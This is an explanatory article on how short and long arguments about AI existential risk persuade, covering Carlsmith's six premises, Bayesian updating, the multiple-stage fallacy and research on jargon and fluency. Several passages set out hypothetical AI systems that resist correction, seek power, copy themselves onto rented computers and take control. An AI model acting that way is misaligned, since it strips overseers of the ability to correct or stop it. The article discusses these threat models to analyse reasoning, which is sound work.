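# How short and long arguments about AI risk persuade, and how people update on claims of catastrophe

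## The arguments about AI catastrophe and how persuasion is measured

Researchers, company heads and politicians disagree about whether advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. People on every side often state their view as a p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI will cause such a catastrophe.

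Many people who worry about AI catastrophe also think that a few plain sentences convince more people than a long technical case. Such views tend to suit the people who hold them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of a recent book on the danger, the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that the cautious and blunt camps among the worried both refuse to adjust their message for publicity, and that each thinks its own message is better publicity. Experiments can provide better evidence, provided it is clear what the arguments are and what would count as a message working.

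### The case and the replies

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) sets out the main case for existential risk in roughly five steps. It is hard to specify exactly what we want an AI system to do. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will probably find some intermediate goals useful, such as staying switched on, gathering resources and keeping its goals as they are. A system that can improve AI may improve itself, perhaps quickly, until it far exceeds human abilities. When people notice that it is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it has a reason to resist, and its resistance succeeds because by then it plans better than they do.

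The best-known recent version is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on the problem for over twenty years. The book supports the point about goals with a comparison to evolution, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) retells. Instead of writing an AI's behaviour by hand, developers use an automatic process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and this process shapes inner drives only indirectly. Evolution favoured humans who sought energy-rich food by giving them a taste for sugar, but once they had the means, they invented sucralose, which is sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to win human approval might, with enough power, drug people into expressing happiness.

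Most of the argument about AI catastrophe concerns systems with the wrong goals, but there are other routes to it, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, reduced the case that AI poses an existential risk to three steps and looked for gaps in it, while allowing that somebody may be able to fill them. One gap is that "goal" can mean different things. A system can reliably tidy a house without searching for every possible way to make it tidier, and most goals become deadly only when a system pursues them relentlessly. Another is the assumption that an AI with slightly wrong values would cause a catastrophe. Grace points out that humans also differ in their values, and that image generators learned to draw faces without missing basic features such as the nose. She therefore asks how close an AI's values have to be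 to human values, and how close training will bring them.

Other critics look at how organisations adopt technology. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system that took commands too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone gave it important ones. They add that the main defences lie outside the model, in hardened infrastructure and better cybersecurity. Believers in the main case answer that a clever enough system would behave well in minor jobs until it was given important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to this objection, and regard deception as an engineering problem that AI will help to solve.

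A more popular reply is that people can simply stop. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer is "don't build one", and others point to the off switch. Swoboda and colleagues find this weak. A superintelligence would foresee the switch, they argue, and before there is a superintelligence people would have to recognise the danger and agree to hold back, which no leading laboratory did when an open letter of 2023 asked for a six-month pause. The part about the switch is only as good as its premise, since it grants the machine nearly unlimited cunning, and that is just what many critics doubt. (Risto Uuk, one of the paper's authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter.)

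Another objection is that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI does now through bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of such a distraction. Even if the objection were right, it would be no reason to lower one's p(doom), because it concerns what deserves attention. Someone with a p(doom) of 10% could accept it fully without changing that estimate.

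In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025) used language models to extract the reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. On existential risk, speakers disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, but seldom about present facts. Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks control is impossible, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ on how fast capability will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. A message made up of facts about today's systems may therefore not address the disagreement at all unless its author connects those facts to a forecast.

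### From one sentence to a book

The shortest well-known form of the case is the *Statement on AI Risk*, a 22-word sentence released on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It says that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. The statement gives no premises and relies on its list of signatories to persuade. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) highlights the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and the two most cited computer scientists, and acknowledges that nobody from Meta's leadership signed. The organisers kept the text short to make it easier to voice the concern and to show how many experts shared it. Pollsters have since asked the public about the statement.

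The next longer format is a list, such as *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It gives each argument in two to four numbered steps, followed by at least one counterargument.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) breaks the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six claims: (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand power; (2) there will be strong incentives to build them; (3) making them safe will be much harder than making them merely attractive to deploy; (4) some deployed systems will seek power in harmful ways; (5) this power-seeking will grow until humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. He defends these claims over nearly fifty pages, then puts a probability on each,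 for a total of about 5%, which he later raised to over 10%.

In their 272-page book, Yudkowsky and Soares claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques, everyone on Earth will die, and they insist that they are not exaggerating. They wrote the book to carry the whole core argument on its own. Readers with further objections can go to a long online supplement, though Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *Resources for Introduction* that nobody needs to read it from end to end.

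These texts differ in what they claim as well as in length. The 22-word statement is about priorities, so someone with a p(doom) of 1% could sincerely sign it. Carlsmith's figure is the probability of one kind of catastrophe by a particular date. The book's claim is conditional on someone building superintelligence, so a reader who fully accepts it but is sure that governments will ban superintelligence should have a low p(doom). So if readers of the three texts end up with different probabilities, length may not be the cause.

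### Four things "short and simple" can mean

People who recommend a short, simple message conflate at least four properties. The first is word count. The second is the number of claims, especially claims that someone could fact-check, which researchers call claim density. The third is the number of reasoning steps between what the reader already accepts and the conclusion. The fourth is technical difficulty, or how much a reader must already know to follow the message.

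A short statement can rest on many premises. Yampolskiy compares keeping a superintelligence under control forever to building a perpetual motion machine. The comparison fits in a sentence and takes no technical training to follow, yet Koçak and colleagues found at least eight premises behind it, including one he never stated, that nobody has kept a complex piece of software free of bugs indefinitely. Across 1,943 conclusions about AI from the podcast, the typical chain of reasoning had five premises, and 76% of the conclusions rested on at least one that the speaker left out. Pessimistic conclusions took slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. Language models produced these counts, which two human coders checked for a sample of thirty speakers, and they cover only one show's guests. Still, they suggest that a brief remark is not usually a brief argument,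 and that speakers seem to expect listeners to fill in the missing premises.

A long text is not necessarily difficult. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a reader who had hoped for a detailed account of how AI systems work complained that the book was vague and its argument completely abstract.

The number of steps in an argument depends on who divides it. Grace presents the main case in three steps, AI Impacts in four, Swoboda and colleagues in five and Carlsmith in six, though they all describe much the same worry. Anyone who reports that "fewer steps persuade better" therefore has to say whose division they used.

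A fair test changes one of the four properties and holds the others fixed. To test word count, researchers could give one group Carlsmith's six premises in 150 words and another group the same claims in 1,500, using the same everyday language. To test difficulty, they could keep the length and premises and replace plain words with jargon. Word count is hard to isolate in practice, because filling the extra 1,350 words with examples or evidence would add new claims, and filling them with repetition may bore people. Comparing the 22-word statement with the book would teach us very little, because all four properties differ and the book lacks the statement's famous signatories.

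### Measuring a change of mind

An obvious but poor way to measure persuasion is to ask people for their p(doom), show them a message and ask again. Answers change when people get the same question twice, because the question itself makes them think. People may also change their answers because they guess what the researcher wants, which is called the demand effect. Someone who reads three paragraphs on extinction between two identical questions can guess that the researcher expects a different answer.

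To measure persuasion, researchers randomly assign people to receive either the message or something else. The сontrol group often gets a text of similar length on an unrelated subject. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average answers afterwards, in points on the question's scale. Suppose the average answer rises from 10% to 16% among readers of the message and from 10% to 12% in the control group. The effect is 4 points, but a before-and-after comparison without a control group would have given 6.

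A control group does not remove the demand effect, because people who read about gardening get no hint of what answer the researchers want. To reduce the effect, researchers can place the key question among others, disguise the purpose of the study, or ask the question in a later survey that seems unrelated. Comparing a short message with a long one on the same subject also helps, because both groups will make much the same guess and the error largely cancels. But this comparison cannot show whether either message works better than no message.

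An answer given a minute after reading may reflect a mood, so good studies survey both groups again some weeks later and check that the people who dropped out did not differ between the groups.

Belief, concern and action are also different outcomes, and a message can shift any of them alone. A reader might raise their estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 10% but do nothing because they see nothing to be done. Another might start to support regulation without changing their estimate, only because they learned that respectable people support it. Saying that one would write to a politician also takes less effort than writing. And a probability means little without the wording and time limit of the question behind it. Swoboda and colleagues complain that writers on both sides use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as if they were interchangeable. If a survey does the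 same, it will group together answers to what are really different questions.

### How far a mind should move

All this tells us how far people moved. How far they ought to have moved is a matter for Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for an update, which is a change in someone's probability for a claim after new evidence or argument. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

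The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Take someone who gives a claim 10%, which is odds of 1 to 9, and who then learns something three times as probable if the claim is true. The odds become 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, and the probability 25%. The same evidence moves other people by quite different amounts:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after (ratio of 3) | Probability after | Change in points |
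|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 to 99 | 1 to 33 | 2.9% | 1.9 |
| 10% | 1 to 9 | 1 to 3 | 25% | 15 |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 |

So a sceptic who shifts by two points may be responding to the evidence just as well as a waverer who shifts by twenty-five. An average effect in points therefore depends partly on who was in the sample.

The multiplication can be repeated only if each new piece of evidence is independent of the earlier ones. Ten independent arguments, each with a ratio of 3, would move the person who started at 10% past 99.9%. But AI Impacts warns that its ten arguments often share evidence or describe the same catastrophe in different terms, in which case most of the later ones should count for little. Style should count for even less, because a gifted writer can make a paragraph gripping whether its claim is true or false. The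 gripping style therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, however strong the paragraph's evidence is.

People are calibrated when events happen about as often as their probabilities imply, so that about a fifth of the things they call 20% likely happen. A single event can't show whether someone is calibrated. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements then settled the question. Neither answer could by itself show that the 2% estimate was a mistake. There is no set of past cases to count for AI catastrophe, so one has to judge people by their record on other forecasts, which can be scored, and by how they handle evidence.

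A message can persuade readers without making them better calibrated. If the evidence supported a 10% probability of AI catastrophe, a warning that raised readers' estimates from 5% to 40% would have a large persuasive effect, but it would increase their error from 5 percentage points to 30. A reassuring article that lowered their estimates from 10% to 1% would also have persuaded them of something false. Since there is no agreed probability of AI catastrophe, an experiment can show that a message changed people's estimates without showing that the change was justified.

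## What compression does to an argument

Logic alone is enough to work out some of the ways an argument's length should affect how probable a reader finds its conclusion. Compressing an argument means restating it in fewer words by dropping steps, evidence or qualifications. Depending on what is dropped, the conclusion may seem more or less probable than it should, or it may become a different claim.

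### One argument at three lengths

Carlsmith's argument that capable AI systems with goals nobody intended would gain control of the world has six premises. The list below restores most of their qualifications. All six concern the years up to 2070, and each one after the first assumes that the earlier ones are true.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, political strategy or persuasion. These systems will make and carry out plans, and will understand what they could gain from power over people.
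2. There will be strong incentives to build and use such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would do so but look attractive enough to use anyway.
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in unintended ways and do great harm, say more than $1 trillion of damage in total.
5. This power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
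6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

As a paragraph, the argument might read:

> In the next few decades, companies will probably learn to build AI systems that make plans and beat the best people at tasks such as research and persuasion. These systems will be so useful that companies will build them even though nobody knows how to give them exactly the goals we want. Power helps with almost any goal, so some of these systems will seize it and keep it permanently.

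And as a sentence:

> AI systems that are cleverer than us and have goals we never intended will take control.

| Part of the argument | Six premises | Paragraph | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit | 2070 | "next few decades" | None |
| Why anyone would build the systems | Premise 2 | "too useful to leave unbuilt" | Gone |
| How hard it is to get the goals right | Harder than building a system that only looks good enough | "nobody knows how" | Part of the description of the systems |
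| A period of damage in which people could react | Premise 4 | Gone | Gone |
| Which systems seize power | Some | Some | Such systems in general |
| Why losing power is a catastrophe | Premise 6 | Gone | Gone |

The third row shows the kind of cut most likely to mislead. Someone who reads the premises can dispute the claim that the machines will have goals we never intended. The compressed sentence makes those goals part of its description of the machines, so a reader who asks only whether such machines would win has already granted the claim.

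Specialists make similar cuts. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses one sentence to summarise the argument he is about to criticise: AI agents with many different aims will want power, "thereby disempowering humanity and causing an existential catastrophe". The word "thereby" replaces all the steps between wanting power and getting it, which Carlsmith covers in his fourth and fifth premises.

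Dropping a qualification can also change what a reader is estimating. Without the 2070 limit, the claim covers later years too, which makes it more probable. Changing "some systems" to "all systems" makes it less probable. A reader who gives Carlsmith's conclusion 5% and the one-sentence version 20% may therefore be consistent.

Compression also tends to remove a writer's doubts. Near the end of his report, Carlsmith admits two general ones that a short retelling has no room for. He suspects that visions of the future as specific as his usually turn out wrong, and he notes that the people he talks to most about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both in his numbers.

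### Multiplying along the chain

When a conclusion needs several premises, its probability is the product of theirs, as long as each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. For three premises:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B if A) × P(C if A and B)

If an argument has six premises and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is 26%. At 90% each, it is 53%. A reader can therefore find every step convincing and still be right to doubt the conclusion.

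| Probability of each premise | 3 premises | 6 premises | 10 premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |
| 60% | 22% | 5% | 0.6% |

Shortening the list of premises doesn't make the conclusion more likely. If a writer merges six premises at 80% into three, each merged premise contains two of the old ones and deserves only 64%, so the conclusion stays at 26%. But a reader may find the three merged premises reasonable, give each of them 80% as before, and arrive at 51%.

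Carlsmith put a number on each of his premises and explained what could make it false:

| Premise | Probability | How it could be false | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems are possible and affordable | 65% | AI progress is too slow | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | Collections of narrower tools do the same work | 52% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build | 40% | Training and testing remove most of the dangerous tendencies | 21% |
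| 4. Some do great harm | 65% | Smaller accidents come first and people respond | 14% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | People contain the problem after the first great damage | 5.4% |
| 6. The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The systems in charge create a good future anyway | 5.1% |

He would add a percentage point or two to this total for scenarios that do not fit the premises. He was unsure of these numbers. The total ranged from about 1% to about 40% when he used low and high values for the premises, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about.

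His May 2022 revision roughly doubled the total, which takes only a small shift at each step in a chain of premises. Six premises at 61% each give about 5%, and six at 68% each give about 10%.

A long case of this kind shows the reader every place to doubt. Someone who thinks that governments would surely act after a trillion dollars of damage can reject premise 5 and ignore the rest. A person who has only heard the sentence would have to think of that objection unaided. (The researchers who reviewed Carlsmith's report did indeed choose very different premises to doubt.)

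### How added detail can make a claim more believable

People often judge a story by how well its parts fit together, and when they do, extra detail makes it more persuasive. If readers instead multiplied the probabilities of each step, longer arguments would usually seem weaker.

The best-known case is the conjunction fallacy, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1983. People commit it when they judge two things more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* retells one of the experiments, about predictions for Ronald Reagan's presidency. In it, 68% of participants thought Reagan was more likely to both support unmarried mothers and cut funds for local governments than to support unmarried mothers. The combination can't be more likely, because every future in which he does both is also one in which he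 does the first. But the spending cut sounded like Reagan, so adding it made the whole prediction sound more like him.

Suppose an AI copies itself onto rented computers, pays a laboratory with stolen money and releases a virus. This story is less probable than "AI will kill us" because more things have to happen, but many people will find it easier to believe because they can picture it. Detail can also make a sceptic's story easier to believe, such as one in which an early accident leads to hearings, a treaty and a safe industry. Tversky and Kahneman found this mistake in people comparing single sentences, so we can't infer from their result how fifty pages of argument affect a reader.

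Tversky and Derek Koehler published a more general account, support theory, in 1994. In their account, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and different descriptions of the same event bring different amounts of evidence to mind. If s(A) is the support that comes to mind for A, and s(B) the support for its alternative B, then:

judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

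Splitting a hypothesis into specific cases usually brings more support for it to mind, because each case reminds people of something they had overlooked. In one study, participants put the probability that a randomly chosen American death had natural causes at 58% on average. Other participants judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average answers added up to 73%.

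A pollster could therefore get a higher p(doom) by asking separately about engineered diseases, automated war and loss of control than by asking about AI catastrophe in general. Listing things that might prevent a catastrophe, such as safety tests, regulation and rival AI systems, works just as well to lower the estimate, because it increases support for the possibility that no catastrophe happens.

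### When a longer case should move the reader

The extra words in a longer argument can justify a higher or lower estimate, depending on what they add. If they reveal a condition the reader had overlooked, the estimate should fall. For example, someone who believed the one-sentence version without asking why people would fail to respond to the first disasters should become less sure after reading premises 4 and 5.

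Evidence for a doubtful premise should raise the overall estimate. If a chapter on why governments respond badly to disasters justifies raising Carlsmith's fifth premise from 40% to 60%, the estimate goes from about 5% to nearly 8%. A chapter on the sixth premise can add almost nothing, however good it is, because that premise is already at 95%. Writers who want to persuade careful readers should focus on the weakest premises.

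Learning of new routes to catastrophe should also raise the estimate. Carlsmith's chain covers only AI systems that seek power against human wishes. AI Impacts' list also includes people using AI to bring about a future most others would hate, and AI speeding up the development of other dangerous technologies. Someone who gave Carlsmith's route 5% and then learned of a separate route with a 3% probability should end up just below 8%.

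Repetition and vivid detail should move nobody, and neither should anything that the reader had already taken into account.

A reader should not simply adopt the writer's confidence. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, shares the pessimism of Yudkowsky and Soares and explains that it comes from years of looking for solutions without finding any. Readers can't get that experience from their book, which is deliberately short. Harms thinks a non-expert who finishes it as pessimistic as the two writers is probably making an error.

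### The quarrel over multiplying

Yudkowsky thinks multiplying probabilities along a chain is a bad method, and calls the resulting mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The example in Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican candidate for president, gave him at best a 50% chance at each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. By late March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%.

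Silver's 2% may have been reasonable in August, as Arbital's account allows. His mistake was to assume that Trump, after winning four stages, would still have only an even chance at the fifth. The most important part of the fallacy is that people treat the stages as independent, even when they know they shouldn't, because it is hard to imagine how much an early success would change their minds.

Suppose, for example, that the world is equally likely to handle AI carefully or carelessly. Each of six premises has a probability of 95% in the careless world and 65% in the careful one. The average is 80%, so someone who treats the premises as independent gets a 26% chance that all six are true. The correct figure is 41%, the average of 74% in the careless world and 8% in the careful one. The simple product is too low because each premise that comes true makes it more likely that the world is the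 careless one, and so makes the next premise more likely too.

Yudkowsky also objects that people avoid extreme probabilities. They hesitate to give a step 98% even when that is warranted, and with enough steps this caution can make anything look unlikely. He adds that people forget there may be other ways to reach the same result. Trump, for example, won enough delegates to avoid a fight at the party convention, so he never had to pass Silver's sixth stage.

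There is some evidence of the effect for AI. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predictions, to judge Carlsmith's premises. Carlsmith reports in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that their probability for the whole argument was 1%, but multiplying their median answers for the six premises gives only about 0.2%. The gap is in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, though some of it may come from combining many people's answers, because a product of medians need not equal the median of the individual products.

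In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (2016) defends estimating the chance of an outcome by multiplying the probabilities of its stages. Yudkowsky had attacked his estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that each of his probabilities assumed success at the earlier stages, and that he could see only one serious route to revival. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and would have signed up if the total had been high enough. He admits that it is hard to fully imagine a surprising early success. But businesses regularly multiply stages to predict how many people will buy something, and he says this works far better than guessing the total.

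One weakness of the comparison with businesses is that a shop can count how many of last month's visitors put something in their basket, while there is no such data on how often societies have kept control of superhuman machines. Kaufman's example shows that multiplication works when the numbers for each step are good, and Yudkowsky can accept that.

Harms had a similar argument with the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The blogger gave a 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligent agents, 70% that ordinary training makes them safe, 70% that better methods work if ordinary training fails, 60% that people shut the systems down after a near miss, and 20% that AI could not defeat humanity anyway. A catastrophe needs all five of these to fail, so its probability is:

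0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 2.6%

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and said he had made each estimate on the assumption that the earlier safeguards had failed. Harms objects that he may not have done so despite saying it, and that the chain leaves out other routes to catastrophe. One is people using AI to do something terrible, to which Bentham's Bulldog himself gave 8%, about three times the 2.6% his chain produced. Quoting 2.6% as his p(doom) would therefore badly misrepresent his view.

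Harms also applies the method to survival instead of catastrophe. To survive the next century alongside superintelligence, humanity has to survive each year of it. If someone gives each year a modest-sounding 99%, the chance of surviving all hundred is 37%, and the chance of catastrophe is 63%. Harms considers this bad reasoning, and offers it to show how much the result depends on which outcome gets divided into steps. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland raises a related worry about Carlsmith's report. He suspects that it lowers estimates of the risk because it focuses on how people might avoid a catastrophe, when they also need to reach a state in which one is very unlikely.

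*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* points out that listing routes can mislead in the opposite direction. Ten independent routes at 10% each would give a 65% chance of catastrophe. But most routes in the AI debate require highly capable systems, so nearly all of those routes would close at once if nobody built such systems.

These are good reasons to distrust the number at the end of a chain, but not to hide the steps. Someone who just announces a p(doom) of 30% is relying on much the same premises as Carlsmith, but nobody can see which of them are weak. Carlsmith himself replies that compressing an argument into very few premises, or estimating the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true.

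A sensible check is to estimate the probability of the same event in more than one way and, if the answers differ, look for the step responsible. Carlsmith's three-premise version, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, also gives about 5%. But he deliberately kept his numbers consistent across versions, so the agreement is not independent support for the estimate.

### Why people compress anyway

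Much compression happens by accident. In *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), Yudkowsky defines inferential distance as the number of steps between what a listener already accepts and what a speaker wants to explain. He argues that humans evolved in bands of at most 200 people who shared nearly all their knowledge. Someone who found an oasis had to say where it was, but never what an oasis was or why people should drink. He thinks people still expect others to be about one step away, and that specialists therefore explain only the last step of an argument and are baffled when nobody follows.

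It is easy to observe people leaving out premises, even though the evolutionary explanation for this habit is hard to test. The podcast guests whom Koçak and colleagues studied usually left out at least one premise. Someone who has thought about AI for ten years may believe that "it will have goals we never intended" is a complete explanation.

Other compression is deliberate, because a large audience will not read much. Raymond Arnold gives the best-known account in *You Get About Five Words*. He estimates that two people who talk for three hours every working day can exchange over four million words in a year, clearing up misunderstandings as they arise. A hundred people may have a few blog posts in common, a thousand people perhaps one, and many thousands only about five words. Arnold warned at the start that his numbers were made up or poorly sourced. *You get about.… how many words exactly?*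 objects that he never explains why the figure is five or whether it could be off by a factor of ten or a hundred, so readers can only take his word for it. The figure deserves little weight, but less of a message plausibly survives as more people have to share it. Short messages are also easier to read and remember.

A writer who expects this can at least choose which words to keep. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is six words long and still includes the condition that someone builds the AI. People who shorten this to "AI will kill everyone" save two words but drop the condition, so a successful ban would prove their claim false.

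## Why short messages are easier to read, believe and pass on

A short message can persuade people without giving them better reasons than a long one. It takes less effort to read, can use everyday words, and usually offers fewer causes to keep track of. More people also finish it. Psychologists have studied these advantages separately, mostly on topics far from AI catastrophe, so applying their results here takes some guesswork.

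### Ease and the feeling of truth

People judge whether a statement is true partly by how easy it feels to read and understand (its processing fluency). In 1999 the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would explain, but not the hard-to-read ones. The colour affected their answers even though it was no evidence of whether a statement was true (its likelihood ratio was 1).

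Repetition also makes a statement easier to process. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that students who rated the truth of plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, gave higher ratings to the ones they had seen before. The average for repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale, and it rose for false statements as well as true ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect, and many laboratories have since replicated it. The effect favours short messages because people can repeat them word for word. Yudkowsky and Soares can say the title of their book in every interview, whereas Carlsmith's fifty pages are too long to repeat that way.

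Most of this research used trivia, which few people have strong feelings about. Repetition may work differently on a disputed subject. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes an experiment that repeatedly exposed 845 people to messages about climate change. With repetition, people who viewed scientific authority favourably found the message easier to understand and became more likely to support action. Those who viewed it unfavourably found the message harder and more tiring, and became less likely to support action. If the same holds for AI, repeating a slogan about extinction will increase support for action among people who trust the researchers behind it and reduce support among people who don't.

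### Plain words

The effect of vocabulary is easier to isolate than the effect of length. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, gave 650 American adults three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Some people read versions with ten technical terms in each paragraph, while others read versions with the same word count that used plain words instead. Ohio State University's *The use of jargon kills people’s interest in science, politics* (2020) gives an example from the paragraph on surgical robots. The technical version refers to "AI integration through motion scaling and tremor reduction", and the plain one describes programming that makes the robot's movements "more precise and less shaky".

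Readers of the plain versions rated the text 5.27 out of 7 for ease, against 4.57 for readers of the jargon versions. Half of the jargon readers could see a definition by holding the mouse over a term. These definitions used the same wording as the plain version, but offering them this way made no detectable difference to how easy the text felt. Bullock and colleagues did not test definitions in the running text or measure how much people understood.

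Plain wording made the text easier to read, which seems to have lowered readers' resistance to the message by an estimated 0.21 points on a seven-point scale. Together, the greater ease and lower resistance seem to have lowered the perceived risk of the technologies by 0.11 points and raised support for them by 0.08. These effects are small. The estimates also treat each step as causing the next, but people gave all their answers in one sitting, and Bullock and colleagues admit that they cannot be sure the links are causal.

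Readers who struggled with the text thought the technology was more dangerous, which complicates applying the usual advice to AI. If a reassuring article is full of jargon, readers may resist it and also become more uneasy. A warning full of jargon might annoy readers but still leave them more worried about AI.

A second paper, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, reports that jargon also made people feel less interested in science and less able to understand it. But Hillary Shulman, Graham Dixon and their co-authors based this finding on the same 650 people, so it is not a replication.

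A new sample gave a more complicated picture. In the first weeks of the COVID-19 lockdowns, Shulman and Bullock (2020), in *Don’t dumb it down*, gave 393 people a message about the virus, about floods or about federal emergency policy, with or without jargon. The technical terms made the policy text feel harder by 0.74 points and the flood text by 0.47, but had no detectable effect on the text about the virus. Shulman and Bullock's explanation is that people put up with hard words when they urgently want the information. (The contrast between the virus and the policy text was clear, while the contrast with floods could have been chance.)

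In their figures, the difficulty that jargon added to the policy text lowered its credibility by about 0.22 points. Apart from this difficulty, jargon raised credibility by about 0.35 points on average across the three subjects, perhaps because technical words sound like expertise. Together, the two estimates suggest that jargon did not lower the policy text's credibility overall, although the sum is rough because the second figure is an average.

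Someone who is already very worried about AI may make the effort to understand a phrase like "instrumental convergence", the idea that many different goals lead to the same intermediate goals. A casual reader probably won't, and the phrase may be new even to AI researchers.

### Easy texts and confident readers

Plain writing may also make readers too sure of themselves. In 2017 Lisa Scharrer and three colleagues at the University of Münster gave laypeople articles about scientific claims, some written for the public and some for experts. The British Psychological Society reports that after reading a popular article, people agreed more with the claim it backed, were more confident that they understood the issue, and were less likely to say they needed to consult an expert. Researchers call this the easiness effect. *Public more likely to ignore experts if science is too easy*, in Times Higher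 Education, quotes the team's suggestion that a simplified account can leave the impression of "a fairly complete picture".

The evidence for it is mixed. Chemistry World's *Research has opened the debate on science communication in the post-truth era* objected that the study had only 73 participants and a moderate effect, in a field where many findings have failed to replicate. Other researchers have since found that people who watched easy animated summaries of studies were more confident. But *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, a survey experiment with 1,192 people, varied only the amount of jargon in a text and did not reproduce the harmful effects. Instead, readers rated the author as more honest and well-meaning when the text had less jargon.

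These results may be compatible, because popular articles use plainer words than expert ones but also leave out methods, exceptions and doubts. The missing detail, rather than the plain wording, may make readers overconfident. No study seems to have tested the two separately.

Readers' existing beliefs also matter. Scharrer et al. (2021) gave people easy or difficult texts that agreed or disagreed with their beliefs. Easy texts made them rely more on their own judgement, but only when the claim agreed with what they already thought. A short, clear paragraph arguing for or against AI takeover could thus make readers who already agree with it feel less need to hear from the other side, though they would have learned little from it.

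### Fewer causes

An explanation can also be simple because it involves few causes. Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, asked students to diagnose an alien called Treda, who had sore "minttels" and purple spots. One disease caused both symptoms, and two other diseases caused one symptom each. When the students didn't know how common the diseases were, 96% preferred the single disease.

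That is a sensible choice, since catching two rare diseases is usually less likely than catching one. So Lombrozo told another 144 students how common each disease was, and in most versions the numbers made the pair more probable. This had some effect on their answers, but even when the pair was ten times as probable, 39% still found the single disease a more satisfying explanation.

Across all the versions, the students as a group behaved as if, before they considered the numbers, an explanation with one cause was about four times as likely as one with two. When the pair of diseases was twice as probable, the odds of the single disease should have been 1 to 2. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 2, or 67%, which is the share of students who chose it.

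In a further experiment, Lombrozo found that choosing the simpler explanation could distort memory. She showed 108 students pictures of aliens with and without each disease, then asked how common the diseases were. The single disease affected about 7% of the aliens. When it was half as probable as the pair of diseases, students who blamed it anyway estimated on average that it affected 19%, while those who blamed the pair estimated 8%.

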